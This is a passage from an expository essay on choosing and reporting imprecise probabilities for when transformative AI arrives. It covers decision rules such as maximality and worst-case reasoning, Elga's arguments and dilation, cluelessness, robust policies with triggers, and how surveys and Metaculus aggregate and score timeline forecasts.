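| Option | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Value at 30% | Maximality | E-admissibility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 | 5 | 30 | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
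| Other work | 5 | 5 | 5 | Permits | Permits | Requires |
| Hedge | 3.3 | 4.5 | 12 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

*Maximality* forbids an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Preparing beats the other work at probabilities above 5% and loses to it at lower ones, so neither rules out the other. The hedge beats preparing below about 4.3% and beats the other work above about 6.7%, so neither rules out the hedge. She may therefore choose any of the three.

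*E-admissibility*, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is best on at least one distribution in the set. The other work is best below 5% and preparing is best above it. The rule forbids the hedge because it is never best. Even at 5%, the hedge is worth 4.5 and the other two options are worth 5 each.

*Maximising the worst case* means rating each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The lowest values are 1 for preparing, 5 for the other work and 3.3 for the hedge, so she must choose the other work. If her set ran from 8% to 30% instead, all three rules would require her to prepare.

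Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a theorem in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* implying that maximality and E-admissibility agree in cases like this one if people can mix their options freely. Suppose the woman can put 35% of her effort into preparing and the rest into the other work. Her expected value is then 3.25 + 35*p*, where *p* is the near-term probability. This is higher than the hedge's value of 3 + 30*p* at every probability, so maximality now forbids the hedge too. Someone who can divide her money or time therefore has little reason to care which of these two rules is correct.

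Under the worst-case rule, she should not prepare, so following the rule is not the same as assuming that AI is coming soon. She is counting the good that she does, and preparing does the least good when early arrival is unlikely. Suppose she instead counts the whole outcome, and the world loses 100 if AI arrives early and she has not prepared. Preparing is then worth 0, while the other work is worth 5 − 100*p*, which is −25 at its worst. Under the same rule she must now prepare, although the difference in value between the two options is the same as before at every probability.

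This is a serious fault in a rule for AI policy, where people could reasonably count either way. The other two rules avoid it because they compare the options on one distribution at a time. Schervish and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that adding the same gains or losses to both options shouldn't change which is better.

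In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) also considers the rule of maximising the best case, which in the original example would require her to prepare. It is hard to see why she should consider only the most favourable distribution in her set for each option, or only the least favourable.

### Whether evidence can call for a set

The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that a set of probabilities is sometimes the only correct response to the evidence. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has a lot of evidence for giving heads a 50% chance. With the bent coin, 50% reflects only a lack of reasons to favour either side. Using a single probability of 50% in both cases hides this difference, which Joyce describes as the difference between the weight of the evidence and its balance.

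Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against this view but shows how natural it is. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to insist on an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. He also cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about questions like the price of copper in twenty years or when a new invention would become obsolete. When transformative AI will arrive seems to be a similar question.

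Defenders of single distributions reply that the weight of evidence behind a probability shows in how much new evidence changes it. One more head barely changes the forecast for the coin that has already been tossed a hundred times. For the bent coin, if every bias starts out equally likely, a single head raises the chance of another from 50% to 67%.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the coin they know. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single distribution over the colors fits both choices. Some of these people may suspect that whoever offers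 the bet has rigged the urn, and a single distribution could represent that suspicion.

### Two projects that a funder might refuse

Elga argues that people with sets of probabilities can turn down a certain gain. His example uses bets, but a funder could face the same choice. Suppose her set of probabilities for AI arriving within 20 years runs from 10% to 80%. Somebody offers her a project that costs 10 and returns 25 if AI does not arrive in that time. Right afterwards, she will be offered another that costs 10 and returns 25 if AI does arrive in that time. She knows about both offers in advance and will learn nothing between them.

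| What she funds | Net value at 10% | Net value at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Late-arrival project only | 12.5 | −5 |
| Early-arrival project only | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Exactly one of the projects will pay off, so funding both guarantees a gain of 5. Anyone with a single probability of early arrival would fund at least one, because the late-arrival project is worthwhile if that probability is below 60% and the early-arrival project is worthwhile if it is above 40%. But the funder's set of probabilities includes both 40% and 60%. If she considers each project separately, maximality and E-admissibility allow her to refuse each one, so she may end up with nothing.

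Elga considers several ways she could prevent this. She could use the middle of her range, 45%, but someone who thinks the evidence doesn't support an exact probability shouldn't accept an exact price for every bet. She could drop the distributions that don't fit the choice she has just made. But then refusing a project would change her opinion about AI, and by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain. Or she could refuse the late-arrival project and plan to accept the other. Elga objects that when the other offer comes, its costs and returns are the same whether or not she has refused a project, so if she cares only about results, she has no reason to keep to the plan.

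Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. But in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that his argument fails against someone who maximises the worst-case expected value and thinks ahead. If this funder accepts the late-arrival project, she will accept the other one too, because adding it turns a possible expected loss of 5 into a certain gain of 5. If she refuses the late-arrival project, she will also refuse the other, because on its own it has a possible expected loss of 7.5. She foresees that she will end up with both projects or neither, so she accepts both.

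Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that reasoning like Elga's would also prove that people can always rank any two goods, which seems too strong.

The plan also looks better for a funder than for Elga's bettor. Before either offer arrives, the funder can compare whole plans. Funding both projects beats funding neither by 5 on every distribution, so maximality forbids the plan of refusing both. She may have no new reason to keep to her plan later, but she can commit the budget now. She should judge related projects together, because a committee that considers proposals one at a time and rejects every uncertain one could miss a combination that is sure to succeed.

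Elga's position is also less demanding than it sounds, because he allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably have different exact probabilities. The funder could follow his advice by picking one distribution from her set and using it for every decision. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would keep her from refusing both projects.

### Evidence that widens a belief

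Learning something can make an imprecise belief less precise, an effect known as dilation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Roger White, someone knows whether AI will arrive within 20 years. He writes the true answer, "early" or "late", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. He then paints the coin to hide which side is heads, and tosses it.

Before looking, the funder gives heads a 50% chance. If "early" lands face up, the coin has landed heads only if AI will arrive early, so her probability of heads becomes 10–80%. If "late" lands face up, it becomes 20–90%. She knows in advance that looking will replace an exact probability with a wide range.

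This can make her avoid free information. Suppose that, after the toss, she can pay $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. Without looking, she expects to gain $5. If she looks, the ticket will be worth only $10 or $20 in the worst case, so she will refuse it under the worst-case rule. She would pay up to $5 not to look. Elga's argument does not defeat this rule, but he mentions this kind of behaviour as a drawback. It conflicts with the principle that people should always wait for relevant evidence if waiting has no downside, which Pedersen and Wheeler call Good's Principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*.

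Dilation is less strange when the members of a group disagree. People who agree about one question could read the same report about AI progress, interpret it using different theories, and reach very different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* also shows that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probabilities wouldn't remove the problem entirely. A funder who wants to avoid a free report should probably change her decision rule rather than skip the report.

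### Consequences nobody can foresee

So far the uncertainty has been about when AI will arrive. Some philosophers think the consequences of our actions are also so hard to foresee that we can't tell whether our actions do more good than harm overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls it "complex cluelessness" when we have some reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be better than another's, and other reasons to expect them to be worse, but can't tell how to weigh those reasons.

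Safety research is a plausible example. It might prevent a disaster, or it might make companies confident enough to build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose its direct benefit is 5 and its indirect effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The total is then between −995 and 1,005, and doubling the direct benefit would still leave it unclear whether the research does more good than harm.

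Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness*, combines this problem with the maximality rule. If the unforeseen effects are large enough, no option beats another on every distribution, so the rule permits nearly everything. He argues that this conflicts with many priorities effective altruists recommend. He concludes that no compelling decision theory supports those priorities if we take both the distant future and the depth of our uncertainty seriously, though he doesn't claim that the priorities are wrong.

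DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, arguing that people can't assign probabilities to many of the futures that matter because they can't even imagine them. He thinks intuitive judgments about which strategy is better overall are far too rough to make up for this. He argues that someone who counts every consequence for everyone, including in the very distant future, should suspend judgment about which strategy is better.

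He also rejects the idea that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. Nobody has shown that they are exactly balanced, and discovering one more effect would probably upset the balance.

The most direct reply is that people have to act somehow, so they should use their best guess. A person who suspends judgment still spends her money or keeps it, and both have consequences she can't foresee. If her judgment is even slightly better than chance, following it will do more good on average than ignoring it. DiGiovanni answers that her judgment may not be better than chance on this scale, because it may be systematically wrong and not just imprecise.

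Critics have also said that if people can sometimes trust a rough judgment about the next ten years, he needs to explain at what point the consequences become too distant or unfamiliar. Another reply is that someone can have evidence about what a better-informed person would choose without being able to reproduce that person's reasoning, as patients do when they trust a doctor. But patients can check whether a doctor's advice tends to work, while nobody has a record of predicting consequences over millions of years.

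A reader who shared Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on a forum in July 2026 was too quick to dismiss DiGiovanni's argument on the grounds that it relies on imprecise probabilities, since Elga has conceded part of his own argument. An exact probability would let the reader rank the options, but the ranking would be no more reliable than the guess it was based on.

DiGiovanni's argument is a real challenge to anyone who claims that safety work is best for all the people who will ever live. It matters much less to someone who wants to prevent a disaster in the next fifty years because it would kill people alive today. His conclusion concerns only reasons that count everyone's welfare equally across all time, and most people have other reasons too. His argument also doesn't support ignoring AI in favour of malaria nets, because saving a child's life has consequences that nobody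 can foresee either.

### Whether such numbers should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that policymakers shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, because these estimates are speculation that looks like measurement when expressed as a number. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has comparable records or theories for AI.

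Disagreement among forecasters supports the view that no single distribution can be defended. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI gave it a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, while a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks some of this disagreement comes from asking for a single number. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. One of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which he calls *Belief*. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. Someone who had to state a probability might say 1/3, the share of visible faces with a star.

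Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could represent very different states of knowledge. An expert might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain there won't be one, or she might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain there won't be one, and ignorant about the rest. In principle, the concerned group and the sceptics could agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

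This makes the disagreement clearer, but it doesn't always help anyone act. The expert who is almost entirely ignorant has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, a range that contains almost any threshold a policymaker might use. The results can also depend heavily on how analysts interpret the experts. If one independent expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, a standard formula gives a combined Belief of 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but 4% if they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn accepts that such methods can give strange results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

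The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid making a judgment about the risk. If a safeguard costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100, a government that rejects it on cost grounds is treating the chance of that loss as less than 5%. One critic pointed out that someone who thinks the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI also can't confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful.

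Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Such policies are easy to support, but the second requirement is too strict as a general rule because it excludes nearly all insurance. If every defensible estimate of the risk were between 8% and 30%, a safeguard that justifies its cost at any risk above 5% would be worth having, even though it would waste money if the risk were zero.

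Their objection is much stronger when the defensible estimates range from 0.1% to 25%. A policymaker who picks 10% from that range and presents it as a finding hides the fact that she chose it. She should instead say which policies would be right at every estimate in the range and which depend on the number she picked.

### Options that do well across the whole set

*Robust decision making* is a method for finding policies of the first kind. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that it uses computers to test strategies against many plausible futures and find the conditions in which they fail. The aim is to improve decisions without first improving predictions. Climate policy is a common application, and Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that trying to predict before acting can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

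Recent work on AI has mostly used the idea without the full method. Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) recommends using several models, learning along the way, and developing policies with the people they affect, but it is about rapid change in general. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether or not they expect rapid progress, because events could force them to make decisions this decade or even during the current presidential term. One proposal, posted on a forum, is to generate thousands of scenarios for AI and look for policies that hold up in nearly all of them.

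Making a step reversible is often the simplest way to make it robust. In the example with a 5% threshold, preparing meant giving up other work worth 5. Suppose the woman could stop preparing after a year if AI turned out to be far away, and still collect 4.5 of that 5. Preparing would then be worthwhile above a near-term probability of about 0.5%. Every probability in her set, from 1% to 30%, is above that threshold, so she should start. This generously assumes that she could recognise the mistake within a year. A government can do something similar by passing a law that expires after five years unless legislators renew it.

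Capacity that would be useful at any date, such as a team able to test new AI systems, also avoids betting on one forecast. But it has to do enough good to justify its lack of focus. Schervish and colleagues give an example that fits this choice. Suppose one project does 1 unit of good only if AI arrives early, another does 1 unit only if it arrives late, and a flexible project does 0.4 in either case, while the chance of early arrival is somewhere between 25% and 75%. The worst-case rule picks the flexible project, because each of the others could have an expected value of only 0.25. But a funder who can split her money equally between the two specialised projects gets 0.5 whenever AI arrives, so in this case the portfolio is more robust than the flexible project.

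A plan with an agreed trigger delays the expensive part until there is more evidence. Suppose the woman spends 1 on getting ready and then does the other work, which is worth 5, unless an agreed warning sign appears. If it does, she drops that work and prepares. The sign appears in time in 60% of the cases where AI arrives within 20 years, and is a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. The plan is worth:

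*p* × (0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 4) + (1 − *p*) × (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1) = 61*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*)

| Option | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Other work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan with a trigger | 4.1 | 6.4 | 20.8 |

The trigger plan does fairly well on every distribution in her set. It is the only option worth at least 4 on all of them and at least 20 at the top of the set. But at 1% she would do 0.9 better by ignoring AI, and at 30% she would do more than 9 better by preparing now.

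The plan depends heavily on its trigger. If the trigger appeared in time in only 30% of early arrivals, the plan would not be the best option at any probability. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a single breakthrough could bring powerful AI with little warning. A vague trigger would be almost as bad, since people could argue about whether it had happened until it was too late to prepare. The plan should therefore name an event that people can check, who will check it, and what they will do next.

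Robust methods still require someone to judge what is likely. Governments don't test their budgets against an alien invasion because they think it too improbable, and someone has to make the same kind of judgment about AI arriving in two years or in five hundred. Adding more extreme possibilities to the set makes a plan look more prudent but can also make it more expensive. If the woman had good evidence that the near-term probability was at least 9%, preparing now would be best under every remaining distribution, and waiting for the trigger would only leave her worse off.

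## How to write down and report a wide belief about arrival

Suppose the woman with the table applies for a grant, and the funder asks when she expects transformative AI. If she gives only her median of 30 years, the funder learns only that she puts the chance of arrival within 20 years between 0% and 50%. In the earlier example, preparing was worthwhile if that chance was above 20%, so the funder can't tell from her answer whether she should prepare.

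### Probabilities for the dates that plans depend on

She can give a more useful answer by starting from her plans and the funder's. Her doctorate takes five years, preparing is useful if AI arrives within 20, her career will last about 40, and the funder may be thinking of endowing an institute for 150. Her answer needs a probability that AI arrives by each of those dates, and a probability that it arrives after the last one or never.

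| Arrival | Plan that depends on it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By year 5 | Doctorate | 13% |
| By year 20 | Preparing for AI | 39% |
| By year 40 | The rest of her career | 56% |
| By year 150 | An institute | 90% |
| After year 150 | – | 7% |
| Never | – | 3% |

Her original table put the last 10% under "later, or never". Dividing it into 7% and 3% is little more than a guess, but to do it she has to say what she means by "never". Her other plans can go ahead as usual if nobody can build transformative AI, but most of them fail if civilisation collapses first.

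A median reported alone also misleads people about how sure the forecaster is. In his Forethought essay, Ord says that almost everyone would understand Kokotajlo's early-2026 median of four years as "between 3 and 5 years". But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. For superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, his 80% interval that January ran from 2027 to 2195.

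Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about dates comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty, both statements are consistent with Ord's own distribution.

### Why "no idea" has no neutral form

If time has no end, no probability distribution makes every future year equally likely, though someone who feels completely ignorant might want one that does. The chances must add up to 100%. If she gives each year a chance of one in a million, the first two million years add up to 200%, and if she gives each year no chance, the total is zero.

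She could set limits, and say that AI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the chance of arrival within 20 years is:

(20 − 1) / (1,000 − 1) ≈ 2%

But she might feel just as ignorant about whether the wait is closer to ten years, a hundred or a thousand. She could then spread her probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait, which gives a third each to years 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000. The chance of arrival within 20 years is now:

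ln(20) / ln(1,000) ≈ 43%

Her median falls from about 500 years to 32. With a threshold of 20%, she should prepare only under the second method, though she has learned nothing about AI in between.

The limits matter as well.

| Range of possible waits | Within 20 years, even over years | Within 20 years, even over the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years | 19% | 65% |
| 1 to 1,000 years | 2% | 43% |
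| 1 to 10,000 years | 0.2% | 33% |
| 1 month to 1,000 years | 2% | 58% |

For someone who doesn't know even roughly when AI will arrive, spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait is more sensible than spreading it evenly over years. An even spread over 1,000 years implies 90% confidence that AI is more than a century away, which is a strong opinion for someone so uncertain. But the logarithmic spread is an opinion too, and lowering its minimum from a year to a month makes it more extreme by putting more probability on early arrival.

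Forecasting sites sometimes use a conventional baseline to represent ignorance. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site compares each forecast with a "chance" baseline, which is flat across the whole range of a question about dates. On a question running from 2020 to 2200, a baseline that was flat over the years would put 11% on the first twenty. If the range ended at 2100 instead, it would put 25% there. This dependence on the range is harmless for keeping score, but it makes the baseline unsuitable as a forecast.

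A better response to feeling ignorant is to look for evidence, as Davidson did when he based his starting probabilities on other ambitious technologies. If she still can't choose between the two methods, she should report a range of 2% to 43% and say that her belief doesn't settle whether to prepare.

### Quantiles and hazard rates

A quantile is the date by which the running total reaches a given percentage. The woman's quantiles are year 4 for 10%, year 9 for 25%, year 30 for 50%, year 70 for 75% and year 150 for 90%. They take up little space and don't depend on what she thinks about the very distant future. But someone whose plan takes 20 years has to interpolate between year 9 and year 30. A straight line between those points gives 38%, which is close to her actual 39%, but the error could be large for a less regular distribution.

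Quantiles also go out of date. If ten years pass without transformative AI and she learns nothing else, her median moves from year 30 to year 52. The hazard rates for the remaining periods stay the same, so a forecast written as hazard rates needs no correction.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if AI hasn't arrived before it | Average yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–4 | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |
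| Years 5–10 | 18% | 20% | 3.7% |
| Years 11–30 | 22% | 31% | 1.8% |
| Years 31–70 | 25% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Years 71–150 | 15% | 60% | 1.1% |

Writing the belief this way shows that her original table implies a sudden drop in the hazard rate, from 4% in year 10 to 1.5% in year 11. She may think that progress will slow once companies can no longer afford much larger systems, but she presumably doesn't expect it to slow so abruptly. She should either smooth the numbers or explain the drop.

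### Scenarios with dates attached

Hazard rates don't say why AI might come early or late, whereas a mixture of scenarios does. She gives each scenario a probability and its own distribution of dates, then takes the weighted average. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of a long international pause in AI development. She gives arrival within 20 years a 15% chance if there is a pause and a 49% chance if there isn't:

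0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 49% = 39%

This is the same 39% as before, but now anyone who disagrees with her about the pause can put in their own number. Metaculus has a question type for such forecasts, in which people enter one distribution of dates assuming some other event happens and another assuming it doesn't.

The forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* suggests building a mixture from the number of ideas that AI still needs. Its writer thinks that AGI depends on several major insights, many of which have to come in sequence, but doesn't know how many are missing. The suggested starting point is a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of events that happen at random at a steady average rate. If *k* insights are missing and they arrive at an average rate of *r* a year, then:

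P(arrival within t years) = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The post gives no worked example, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose researchers have one such insight every ten years on average, and there is a 20% chance that AI needs one more, a 40% chance that it needs three more, and a 40% chance that it needs eight more.

| Arrival within | One insight missing | Three missing | Eight missing | Mixture |
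|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 63% | 8% | About 0% | 16% |
| 20 years | 86% | 32% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 50 years | 99% | 88% | 13% | 60% |
| 100 years | About 100% | 99.7% | 78% | 91% |

If 20 years go by without AI, and nobody can tell how many insights have arrived, the chance that only one was missing at the start falls from 20% to 4%.

The next step in the post is to adjust the mixture for how many people will be doing original AI research. If twice as many researchers meant twice as many insights, the 20-year figure would rise from 30% to 52%. The writer would probably expect a smaller rise, because he or she has argued that extra people barely speed up work that has to happen in sequence. The writer also has almost no idea how many people will be doing this research in 15 years.

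This kind of mixture suits someone whose uncertainty is about missing ideas. It suits Kokotajlo and Lifland less well, because their forecasts rely mainly on trends in what AI can already do. The tail in this example is thin, with less than 1% of the probability beyond year 150, because the rate of insights is known. Uncertainty about that rate would thicken the tail, as uncertainty about the hazard rate did earlier.

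### Ranges of probability

The post's own forecast is looser than an Erlang mixture. It gives AGI a 3–10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% over the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. The writer was reluctant to give numbers at all, fearing that other people would copy them without understanding the reasons. The writer also worried that a single probability combines questions they had thought about with ones they hadn't, such as the number of future researchers.

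Ranges are a fair way to show this uncertainty. Those for the two periods add up to 43–55%, which is consistent with the stated median. If a plan is worthwhile whenever the chance of AGI in the first period exceeds 2%, the whole range supports it. If the threshold is 5%, the range shows that the forecast doesn't settle whether the plan is worthwhile, which an average of 6.5% would have hidden.

People easily confuse a range of probabilities with a range of dates. "Between 3% and 10% by 2040" means the forecaster can't settle on one probability, while "between 2030 and 2090, with 80% probability" can come from someone with exact probabilities. A forecaster who uses both should explain the difference.

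### When a median comes with a condition

Some published dates assume that AI will arrive by a certain year. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% and a median date of 2050.

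The second answer covers only futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall chance by any date is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts give only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 overall. Their unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that year at about 2057. This is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. An exact figure would require combining each person's two answers before taking the median.

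The condition matters more for sceptics. Someone who gave the event only a 40% chance before 2100 could have the same conditional median of 2050, but would have no unconditional median this century. The Institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without stating the condition, so readers could easily take it for an unconditional date.

The definition is also demanding. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The remaining 20% covers later arrival, no arrival, and a future in which such a system exists but half the panel does not call it AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the same panel because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict a panel's verdict, according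 to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### What happens to survey answers before publication

The method used to combine thousands of individual survey answers into one forecast can change the result by decades. Tom Adamczewski tested this for AI Impacts in 2024, using the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The pooled median of 2073 comes from his reanalysis.

Each researcher had given three points, such as the years by which a milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This curve describes the arrival date itself, rather than an unknown hazard rate. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One researcher gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

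Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits to individuals' answers were extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

The form of the question mattered far more. Researchers who were asked to name the year for a given probability predicted much earlier arrival than those who were asked to name the probability for a given year. Anyone writing down her own forecast can ask herself both questions. If she says AI will have a 50% chance of arriving by a date 20 years away, but gives only 30% when asked how likely it is to arrive within 20 years, she should work out which she believes before publishing either.

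The method used to combine forecasts also matters. Suppose a funder consults three forecasters. Two give AI a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 99% chance within 100. The third gives 60% and 70%, because he thinks that if current methods fail, AI may never arrive.

| | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 21% | 89% |
| Median of the three | 1% | 99% |

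The median ignores the third forecaster at both dates, so it produces a narrower distribution than the average. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he checked.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, taking medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

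(His table has 2110 for the second median, where the published figure was 2116.)

The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than the forecast from either question alone. This happens because taking medians removes most of the influence of the researchers who expect a very long wait. Pooling can't cause it, since a mixture of two distributions reaches 80% somewhere between the dates when each of them does.

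Adamczewski has very little confidence that medians are an improvement, and he chose them partly for convenience. Averaging is better for a funder who thinks each of the three forecasters is equally likely to be right, because it gives the probability she needs to calculate expected value. The average is 21%, which makes preparing just worthwhile, whereas using the median of 1% would have led her to do nothing.

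A weakness of averaging probabilities is that the result barely reflects differences between small chances. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, even though that estimate is ten times lower. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability would give a larger drop, from 3.2% to 1.0%. But with that method a single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%, and many of the researchers gave 0% or 100%.

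Averaging the years is the worst option. The researchers' average answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

A combined curve also hides how much people disagree. Adamczewski found that the probabilities individuals implied for automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 included one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so an average in the middle describes almost none of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of experts' forecasts about AI, found that disagreement between people accounted for about half of the total variation and each person's own uncertainty for the other half, so reporting only one leaves out about half the spread.

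Adamczewski therefore recommends giving two dates from the combined curve and the range of opinion at each. On his figures, the median expert puts the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%, while the middle half of experts put it between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. The narrow band around the average in earlier charts showed only how precisely the survey had estimated that average, though some readers may have taken it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the entire chart.

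### Dates past the end of the question

Every question about dates covers a limited range. Metaculus lets the writer of a question choose closed bounds, which force all of the probability inside the range, or open bounds, which allow some outside it. If the event hasn't happened by an open upper bound, the question resolves as later than that date. For example, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as "> March 29, 2022". Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends open bounds if there is even a small chance of an outcome beyond them.

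Metaculus' best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), runs until the end of 2199. In August 2025, the combined forecast of 1,741 people had a median of July 2032, with the middle half between November 2027 and December 2041. Metaculus separately listed a 1.4% probability for dates after 2199. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also on Metaculus, covers an easier milestone. In February 2025, its forecast had a 2.0% probability beyond the question's upper bound, the start of 2200.

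These small remainders combine "in 2300" with "never", so they can't replace a separate figure for "never". They are also probably too low, because the site combines forecasts by taking medians, which tends to shrink the tails, and nobody forecasting today will be alive in 2200 to receive a score. According to Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*, an undated note about an older version of the site, forecasters then couldn't set the share beyond the bound by hand. The site calculated it from the curve they had drawn. Someone who was fairly sure of a date in the 2030s but gave "never" a 10% chance couldn't have entered that belief.

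### Scoring a wide forecast

One wide forecast can still turn out better than another. Forecasts are usually compared with a *proper* scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. If the only test were whether the date falls inside the 80% interval, anyone could pass by making the interval enormous.

Metaculus bases its scores on one such rule, the logarithmic score, where higher is better. For a question about dates, this score is the natural logarithm of the height of the forecast curve at the date when the event happens. If the forecast is a list of yearly probabilities, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the year when the event happens.

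Suppose one person puts 90% probability on years 1–20 and 10% on years 21–200, spread evenly within each period. Another puts 0.5% on each of the 200 years.

| Forecast | Score if AI arrives in year 8 | Score if AI arrives in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first 20 years | −3.1 | −7.5 |
| Even over 200 years | −5.3 | −5.3 |

The wider forecast scores 2.2 points worse than the narrower one if AI comes in the first 20 years, because it put most of its probability on dates when AI didn't arrive, and 2.2 points better if AI comes later. The first person thinks arrival in the first 20 years is nine times as likely as later arrival, so if he submitted the even forecast to seem modest, he would expect to lose about 1.8 points.

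The rule is harder on overconfidence. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 99.9% instead of 99% gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. A person who calls AI "almost certain" by some year should think about which of those numbers he means. (Metaculus adds a small constant to every curve so that no single surprise can produce an infinite loss.)

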